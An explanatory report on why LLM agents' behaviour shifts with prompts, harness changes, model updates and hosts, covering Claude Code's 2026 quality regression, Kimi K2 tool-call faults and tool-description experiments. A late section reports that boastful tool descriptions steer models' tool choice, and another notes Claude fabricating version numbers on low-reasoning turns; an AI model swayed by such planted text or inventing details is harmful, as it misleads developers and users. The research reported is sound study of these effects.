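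Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files did increase costs by 20 to 23 percent, partly because the agents ran more tests and read more of the repository. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python repositories, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

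The agents had not ignored the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Overviews of the repository, which vendors recommend including, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

The success rate is a poor measure of what many of these files are for, because the tests still pass if a team requires uv and the agent fixes the bug with a different tool. The two studies give little reason to expect a general description to make an agent better at fixing bugs, but the figures for uv are a good reason to write down team rules that the agent couldn't have guessed. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to such rules.

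### Format and wording

Changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can also affect the result, and early studies found large effects. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) cites one in which superficial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

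Format usually affects recent models less, with some large exceptions. In Eliav's test, switching the rules between plain text and Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, changed the share of rules followed by at most about 5 percentage points. But writing 40 rules as continuous prose lowered the share Gemini 3.5 Flash followed by 18 points, while the other four models hardly changed. In a separate test with about 128,000 tokens of reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38 percent of factual questions correctly when the material was in plain text and 82 to 87 percent when it was in three other formats.

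Wording can also change the outcome of a comparison. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared how much different models benefit from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Rewording the request changed which model benefited more in 13.2 percent of model pairs on one mathematics benchmark and 9.3 percent on another. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which measures how far a confident assertion sways a model's answer, found average effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points with three wordings of the same test. A team that compares two models with a single prompt may therefore be measuring which model suits that wording.

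### Prompts carried over to a new model

Vendors' guides describe changes between models in both default behaviour and responses to instructions. In 2025, Anthropic told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models that they might have to request it explicitly from Claude 4. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions, so an unattended agent might stop and wait for an answer.

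Instructions that are already in the prompt can also start or stop working. Earlier Claude models interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped them, but Claude Opus 4.7 takes them literally, so a forgotten line that never had any effect may start to have one. Anthropic advised users to retune their prompts when it released that model in April 2026. Lines such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests they did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic warns that if a developer relied on such a line and set a low output limit, the model can use the whole limit on thinking and return no text.

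Old instructions can also do harm when the model follows them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often prescribe each step because earlier models needed the help, and that this can lead to "overly mechanical answers" from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives a similar warning about instruction files written for earlier models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI advises starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job. That makes sense for instructions about method, but a smaller prompt leaves more to the model's defaults, which is risky unless the team tests for the behaviour it wants.

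After a model update, the same prompt can fail on inputs it used to handle, even if average accuracy improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) gave successive Gemini models the same prompt for grading search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than its 3.1 predecessor, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the items that the older model had graded correctly. The figure was 2.3 percent for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

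Finding such losses takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time. The company then built a set of test tasks, which it runs on each new model to find the prompts that need rewriting, and this reduced the work to a couple of weeks. Such tests cover only the requirements that someone has written down. If a travel company has no test for visa reminders, its prompt could pass every test on model B even though the reminders no longer appear.

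## Claude Code in spring 2026: a default, a cache bug and one line of prompt

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it was forgetful and careless, although they were using the same models as before. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made itself.

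All three changes were in the harness. Anthropic reported that its API and the software that computes the answers were unaffected, unlike in 2025, when faults in its serving stack made answers worse. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, which are related products.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Long waits during which the program seemed frozen; heavy token use |
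| Old reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour, instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster and cheaper return to an old session |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 wrote at length |

### The default that most users kept

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high by default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared to hang. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box.

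Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. In response, Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see with a startup notice and a selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for one turn. Most users still stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic doesn't explain why so many people kept a setting they had been free to change. The dialog's timing probably contributed, because it appeared before users had seen any effect. The harm came later, as occasional bad edits that could just as well have come from bad luck or a poor prompt, and nobody could see the edits that high effort would have produced. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the dialog on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. One user replied that he hadn't known about the new default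 until the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

The controls were also confusing. Users could set effort in a settings file, an environment variable, a typed command or a keyword in the chat. The typed command also offered a "max" level, which applied only to the current conversation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not change the default effort level.

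Some users may have liked the medium setting. Another commenter guessed that most people use Claude Code for routine web pages and would rather have quick answers than good performance on very hard problems. Usage data can't distinguish users who prefer the default from users who never noticed it, because both leave the setting alone.

Since the reversal, Claude Code has defaulted to high effort for most models and to "xhigh", one level above it, for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, users who had never chosen a level moved to xhigh automatically. Anyone who had set high in March to avoid the medium default presumably stayed at high, which is now below the default for Opus 4.7.

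### What the cache bug removed

With each request, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, including the reasoning behind earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic caches this text, which means it stores the results of processing it and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. In an active conversation, only the newest message then needs processing.

Claude Code's cache expires after an hour without activity. On Hacker News, Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation. The first message after an idle hour would send all those tokens to the cache again and use up a large part of the user's allowance. To reduce this, Anthropic first advised people to clear old conversations. It then tested removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from the context, and removing old reasoning worked best.

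Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning only once, on the first request after an idle hour, since that request had to be processed from scratch anyway. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later request in that session, with the API set to keep only the latest block.

Suppose a user works through three turns, which produce reasoning blocks R1, R2 and R3, and then takes a 70-minute break. The table shows which earlier reasoning the model receives at the start of each later turn, assuming the planned version never put cleared blocks back.

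| Turn | No clearing | As planned | With the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (first after lunch) | R1, R2, R3 | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R1 to R4 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R1 to R5 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R1 to R6 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

At turn 4 the planned and the faulty versions are identical, so a test that stopped after the first request would have passed.

By turn 7 the model's context still contains every edit it made, but most of the reasoning behind those edits is gone. If the reasoning at turn 4 showed that an odd-looking function had to stay as it was because another program relied on it, the model might "repair" that function at turn 7. Users could make the loss worse by sending a message while the model was using a tool, because that started a new turn and removed the reasoning for the unfinished task too. Anthropic connects the bug to the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that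 users had reported.

The bug also caused cache misses. A cached text can be reused only up to the first point where the new text differs, so when Claude Code dropped R3 from the request at turn 5, Anthropic had to process everything after the gap again. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an audit of one engineer's Claude Code logs, uses API prices of $1.50 per million tokens for reading from the cache and $18.75 for writing to it. At those prices, 100,000 tokens after the gap would cost about $1.88 instead of $0.15. Subscribers have a usage allowance instead of a bill per token, and Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some of them reached their limits sooner than expected.

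Some users routinely left sessions idle for an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Others objected to the plan itself, even without the bug. One user in the Hacker News thread wanted Claude Code to show the cost of resuming a conversation and let him decide whether to give up the old reasoning.

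### Testing the prompt line by line

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more output tokens. In preparing for the model, Anthropic tried to reduce the length through training, the product's design and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt included the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

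The line went through several weeks of internal testing without any drop in the evaluations Anthropic ran. It shipped with Opus 4.7 on April 16 and also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had not needed it. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations than before. If S is the score of model *m* on evaluation *e*, and *P* is the full prompt, the effect of a line ℓ is

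effect(ℓ) = S(m, e, P) − S(m, e, P without ℓ)

One evaluation showed a drop of 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

xAI had used the same method on Grok's prompt, but it was looking for extremist posts, which anyone can recognise. A drop of 3 percent is invisible in a single answer and takes a large number of test runs to distinguish from chance. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of runs, and it doesn't say whether the 3 percent is relative or in percentage points. A team that tries many evaluations will also find some drops by luck. The same result on two models makes luck a less likely explanation here, though the two models are close relatives.

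Anthropic says the line did damage "in combination with other prompt changes", and removing one line at a time can miss such combined effects. Suppose two lines both ask for brevity, and the model scores 80 with both lines, 80 with either one alone, and 83 with neither. Removing each line separately would show no effect, although together they lower the score by three points. To detect the effect, a team has to remove related lines together.

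The reason a word limit would make code worse is less certain. Whatever the model writes between tool calls becomes part of its context, so notes such as "the tests expect a list, not a string" can help it several steps later. A 25-word limit leaves less room for them. This explanation fits Anthropic's remark that the longer answers help on hard problems, but the company did not publish a test of the explanation.

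### Why reviews, tests and staff missed the faults

The caching change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few automated tests are likely to wait that long. It also came from the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended thinking, so a reviewer who saw the code for only one of them could easily miss it.

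Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. Many employees were also running builds meant for testing new features instead of the version customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It does not say how many users had the bug.

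In February, Willison (2026) quoted the Claude Code team as saying that it monitors how often requests hit the cache and declares an incident if the rate falls too low. The bug might have been expected to trigger an alert, since it caused misses on turn after turn in the affected sessions. Anthropic doesn't mention one in its postmortem, and a fall limited to some old sessions may have barely changed the average rate.

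The three faults began and ended on different dates, so people comparing notes online contradicted each other while describing their own sessions accurately. A user on the default effort who always worked in short sessions would have noticed a decline on March 4 and a recovery on April 7. Someone who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight would have had no trouble until March 26. None of the faults was active between April 10 and April 16. Then the word limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so any new decline looked like the new model's fault. Anthropic says it started looking into reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. It also says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

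After finding the bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated review tool again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was bad, and it doesn't report how often the tool raises false alarms on good code, which matters to a team that has to read every warning.

### The audit from AMD

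The most detailed evidence from users came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. In early April she filed a complaint on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The complaint contained an audit that Ben Vanik had asked Claude to write from his logs, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

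| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 | Mar 24 to Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

The audit was right that something got worse in early March. The agent looked at fewer files before editing and corrected itself more often, as one would expect from less reasoning. Interruptions nearly doubled in the last period, when the cache bug began, although the audit can't show that the bug caused the increase.

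The audit attributes the decline to shallower thinking, which fits the lower default effort. Its argument from timing is weaker. It points out that quality fell just as Claude Code started hiding the model's thinking from users, a change that began on March 5 and was complete by March 12. But the default effort had dropped on March 4, so almost anything that started that week would have coincided with the decline. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, not the thinking itself.

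The finding that the decline started in February, before any of the three changes, is harder to explain. The audit estimates the length of hidden thinking from a signature attached to each block, which correlated at 0.97 with the length of the thinking where both were available. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Cherny pointed to the release of Opus 4.6 on February 9, which introduced adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model sets the length of its own thinking. The audit's "good" period runs until February 12, so the audit partly compares two different models. But Vanik, commenting under Cherny's reply, said that he had turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to the maximum. If that is right, none of adaptive thinking, the default or the postmortem explains his results.

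Other parts of the audit are weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik had added its phrases in response to incidents, so the earlier zero is weak evidence. The audit also reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, but February's count is probably incomplete. It shows 1,498 requests for the whole month, while the audit's other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks of the study alone. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at once to running ten or more, which makes the months hard to compare.

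Individual transcripts were more useful for finding a cause. One user sent Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions, and Cherny found that all of them had used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got similarly poor results. Anthropic did not include this problem in its postmortem. The workaround isn't available for Opus 4.7, which does not support a fixed thinking budget.

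### Anthropic's early replies

Much of the anger was about how long Anthropic took to acknowledge a fault. Cherny first told users that the hidden thinking was harmless and that a dialog had announced the new default, and the GitHub complaint was closed. Hours later, he described a possible fault in adaptive thinking in a forum comment that few customers would see. As Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame, and some of them felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and said the postmortem fully documented the causes.

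Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save it. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, though it told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. All three changes were meant to reduce the tokens or time a task takes, which also saves Anthropic money. That is a reason to think cost influenced the decisions. But users had also complained about slow answers and usage limits, and the worst of the three faults was a bug that wasted computing power.

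Some figures circulating at the time don't measure what they seem to. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These nearly identical results come from different models, so they aren't evidence of a decline in spring. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. His team's measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 3 percent.

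### The promised remedies

Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on April 23 and promised to:

- have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code;
- improve its automated code review and give it access to more repositories;
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations;
- make prompt changes easier to review, and apply changes meant for one model only to that model;
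- test any change that might reduce intelligence for longer, and release it gradually;
- explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub.

Anthropic added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md file for the rule about changes meant for one model. An agent can fail to follow such a file, so the evaluations on each model are the stronger safeguard.

Most of these promises concern internal procedures that outsiders can't check, and the public evidence since April is thin. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found other brevity instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had removed the word limits. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better results. One user's experience with a script that addressed five problems at once is too little to confirm Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ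 treats it as confirmation. It is still a reason to test the remaining brevity instructions as a group.

InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. In an automated pipeline, a developer might not notice the lower quality until several steps later. A later comparison by systima, *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*, recorded the traffic between the two coding agents and Anthropic's endpoint and found that Claude Code used its cache much less efficiently than OpenCode, a rival harness. The comparison measured cost and not code quality, but users can also log what the harness sends, without Anthropic's help, to see whether an instruction has been added or a block of history is missing.

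## Tool calls: Kimi K2 on outside hosts and experiments with tool descriptions

Anyone who logs Claude Code's traffic can read the tool definitions it sends and the tool calls that come back, but not what Anthropic's servers do in between. Open-weight models let outsiders inspect that part too, because the weights, the chat template and often the serving software are public. The best-documented case is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 2025, K2 called tools much less reliably on some companies' servers than on Moonshot's own, although all offered it under the same name.

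### From definition to result

The kettle shop's assistant has a tool for looking up orders. Each use of it takes four steps:

1. The harness sends the definition of the tool, named "look_up_order", and the chat template turns it into text in the context. The part of the definition that lists the arguments and their types is called a schema.
2. The model writes a call, one token at a time. K2's calls consist of an opening marker, an identifier such as "functions.look_up_order:0", the arguments in a data format called JSON, and a closing marker.
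3. A parser in the serving stack looks for the markers and converts the text between them into structured data. The reply also carries a finish reason, which is "tool_calls" for a call and "stop" for an ordinary answer.
4. The harness runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model with the rest of the conversation.

The model never receives the code that runs in step 4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Docs to Descriptions* that the model has to choose a tool from its name, description and schema alone.

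Like any model output, the call in step 2 can be malformed. Serving software can prevent this with constrained decoding, which assigns zero probability to any next token that would break the required format, but not every host uses it. When something goes wrong in the first three steps, the developer sees a broken or missing tool call and will probably blame the model or the prompt.

### Moonshot's test of other hosts

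Any company can host K2 by running it on its own servers and selling access. After the release, users complained about K2's tool calls, and Moonshot found large differences between hosts. Customers often chose a host by price and speed. They had "no easy way to check" anything else, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. Moonshot therefore built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API.

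The test measures whether the host and Moonshot's API agree on when to call a tool. Let *H* be the number of requests on which the host called a tool, *M* the number on which Moonshot's API did, and *B* the number on which both did. Precision is B/H, recall is B/M, and the agreement score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2B / (H + M)

It also measures schema accuracy, the share of the host's tool calls with arguments that fit the schema.

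Because of sampling, even Moonshot's own API gives somewhat different results from run to run. Agreement between its runs averaged 84 percent for K2-0905, the September 2025 version of the model, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80. The table shows some of the results from November 15, 2025.

| Host or software | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
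| Moonshot's API | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Together called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Groq's calls were all valid, but it often differed from Moonshot's API on when to make one. Nebius made far too few calls. Its score implies that *B* was about 485, compared with 1,274 for *M*, so Nebius missed about 62 percent of the calls that Moonshot's API made. On such a host, the shop's assistant would often answer a question about an order without looking the order up.

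A host can also diverge from Moonshot's API by calling tools too often. In the test of K2 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, Chutes called tools on 3,657 requests and Moonshot's API on 1,958. A host that does well on one model may do worse on the next. DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 100 percent for K2-0905 but 86.9 percent for K2 Thinking.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. Its agreement score measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's own API, so a host that made more sensible decisions than Moonshot would lose points. Schema accuracy is more objective, though a valid call can still contain the wrong order number. Moonshot published the script and half of the requests, so hosts can check much of the result themselves. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an outside adaptation, replays a published set of 2,000 requests.

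### Three faults between K2 and vLLM

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot's test on it with K2-0905. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls in the results the engineer used for comparison. K2 on vLLM produced 218.

Most of the requests that should have led to a tool call ended with "stop". To find out why, the engineer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the resulting text to an endpoint that accepts raw text. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights were the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

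K2's template ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the serving software passes it a particular parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes only parameters that the template function explicitly declares. K2's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. Moonshot's Kimi team fixed this by declaring the parameter in the model's published files, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM that would let standard template parameters through.

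The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. An assistant message that contains only a tool call has an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty text into its standard internal form, a list with one empty item, but K2's template was written for plain text. The template therefore printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt just before the old tool call. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both forms.

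The remaining fault was in the parser. K2's identifiers should look like "functions.search:0", but a conversation history from another system may contain "search:0". The model tended to imitate that format and write "search:2". vLLM's parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, so it discarded an otherwise usable call when there was none. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by renaming all old identifiers before the model receives them. The Kimi team recommended that other hosts do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the template had already made the wrong identifiers rarer, since a cleaner history gave the model fewer errors to imitate.

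After the fixes, K2 on vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls according to the final table (the text gives 971, perhaps from another run). Its agreement with Moonshot's API was 83.6 percent, almost exactly the average for Moonshot's API compared with itself. Ordinary monitoring would have missed the problem, because the setup completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests both before and after the fixes.

K2 still made 318 invalid calls. In some, it called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot's API prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

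Some of the reliability that Moonshot's customers attribute to K2 therefore comes from software Moonshot runs around it, which a company that downloads the weights doesn't get. In the November results, vLLM, SGLang (another open-source serving program) and four hosts all had schema accuracies between 72 and 76 percent. That is probably close to what K2-0905 achieves on these requests without constrained decoding.

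Hosts also decide what to do with a broken call. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on Groq's user forum, a customer posted a failed attempt to check a calendar, in which K2 had written the opening marker twice, added the Spanish word "función" and garbled the tool's name into "check_check_availability". Groq replied that its parser now detected more of these failures and returned an error so that the customer's software could try again, and that the company was also working on constrained decoding. A host that turns malformed calls into errors can reach a schema accuracy of 100 percent, because only the calls it returns are counted, but its results will agree less with Moonshot's. This may partly explain Groq's unusual pair of scores.

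### Other differences between hosts

Moonshot replaced the test in 2026 with a broader one, released alongside Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 when the model is thinking. Moonshot also found other discrepancies, which were widespread among the hosts it tested.

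The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the parameter limits, and only hosts that pass go on to the benchmarks. Two of these use images. One is a five-minute check for obvious faults, and the other tests more fully how the host prepares images for the model. A set of competition mathematics problems requires very long answers, which expose memory faults and losses from quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory) that short tests miss. The verifier still includes the tool-call test, along with a coding test for agents that Moonshot has not released. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so few developers will run it often. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard.

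Even a host that passes all these tests can differ in ways that matter to a product. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the official ones, but speed and context length varied widely. Tool definitions and results take up context, so an assistant with many tools can work at one host and run out of room at another. Error reporting also varied. Some hosts sent a success status code with an empty reply or an error message, which a harness that checks only the code would treat as an answer. The study didn't measure the quality of tool calls. Several of its authors also work on a service that routes requests between hosts, which gives them an interest in finding differences.

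Some hosts change the prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the prompt token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts the official chat template should produce. The counts differed at 44 percent of the endpoints, and some of these had added hidden system prompts. Any developer using an open-weight model can make this comparison, because the template is public and hosts report token counts with each reply.

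The choice of serving program can also affect the answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the program, keeping the weights, prompts, sampling settings, numerical precision and hardware fixed. One model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs. Pape and colleagues attribute this partly to default settings that a host could correct and partly to small numerical differences caused by speed optimisations.

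### Descriptions and the choice of tool

Even when the host stays the same, the wording of a tool definition can determine which tool the model uses.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from an established benchmark, each needing one tool. They gave the model two copies of that tool, identical except that one copy's description had been edited. A model counted as using a copy correctly if it called that copy with the right arguments and made no wrong calls to it.

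The order in which the tools were listed strongly affected which one a model used. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never correctly used the second. To control for this, the researchers ran every request in both orders, which gave 516 test cases.

| Edit to one description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
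|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to be used whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

Adding one boastful sentence to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 use it about seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and the combined edits raised the ratio to twelve. The edits did not improve the results. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in about 80 percent of cases regardless of the description.

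The effects varied between models. In a larger comparison of ten models, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the most sensitive to boasting. It correctly used the edited tool in 87.2 percent of cases and the original in 0.0 percent. Reasoning before the choice evidently didn't make it less susceptible. All ten are older models, and most of the open ones are small, so the exact ratios probably don't apply to models from late 2026.

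If both tools do the same job, the user may not care which one the model picks, but the developer may care a good deal if one costs more, sends data to another company or searches an outdated copy of the help pages. An outside supplier can write the more persuasive tool description, and the developer may never read it.

Third parties write many of the tool descriptions that models receive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and supplies their definitions.

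Many of these descriptions are poor. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang and colleagues compared descriptions with code for 10,831 MCP servers and sorted the problems into 18 types. In 7,894 of the servers, about 73 percent, they found tool names that other tools also used. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns. Shared names such as "read_file" are harmless when a server is used alone, but they become ambiguous when a developer connects several servers. The individual counts are best treated as estimates because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, helped identify the types of fault.

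The researchers then rewrote descriptions for ten kinds of server and sent 100 queries to each. Stating clearly what a tool does and when to use it raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini selected it from 6.2 to 17.8 percent. Accurate descriptions added 8.8 points and complete ones 5.9. When equivalent servers competed, the one with the good description was selected 72 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The researchers replaced the tools' names with random strings, which probably exaggerates the importance of descriptions compared with normal use, where a name like "look_up_order" already gives the model a lot of information.

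Both honest and boastful tool descriptions attract calls, and the model can't tell which are honest by reading them. Faghih and colleagues conclude that models need information about how a tool has behaved in past use.

### Structured calls and plain-language answers

The required format of a tool call may also make the choice harder. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) compares ordinary structured calls with a plain-language alternative, in which a prompt lists the tools and the model writes a short thought, then marks each tool YES or NO. A simple program runs the tools marked YES, and the reply to the user is written in a separate step.

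The experiments tested ten models on 16 messages to the support desk of a fictional music venue and 16 to a mental health assistant. Each model received each message five times per condition, with two versions of the prompts, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools.

Accuracy rose from 69.1 percent with structured calls to 87.5 percent with plain language. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average and closed models 10.6. GPT-5 rose from 86 to 92 percent, and Kimi K2 from 40 to 90 percent.

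K2's 50-point gain is suspiciously large. Johnson and colleagues accessed the open-weight models through Together, the host where more than a quarter of K2-0905's calls failed Moonshot's validity check. A parser fault at the host would lower the score for structured calls but not the plain-language score, so some of the gain may come from Together's serving software rather than K2's difficulty with JSON. Repeating the comparison on Moonshot's own API would help settle this.

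Besides changing the format, the alternative makes the model consider every tool in turn and separates choosing tools from writing the answer. Messages that needed several tools failed more often with structured calls, which suggests that going through the list is part of the benefit. The tools in the experiment took no arguments, but the shop's order lookup needs an order number, so its developer would have to find a reliable way to extract one from plain text. The developer would also have to run a separate selection step on every message, including those that need no tool.

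### Why a changed prompt can leave tool choice alone

*AgentProv* found that changes in wording don't always disturb a model's choice of tools, despite what the experiments with descriptions might suggest. Wang and colleagues wanted to identify a model by its habits in choosing tools, as part of a test for whether a host has substituted a different model. Such a test would be useless if every hidden system prompt changed those habits.

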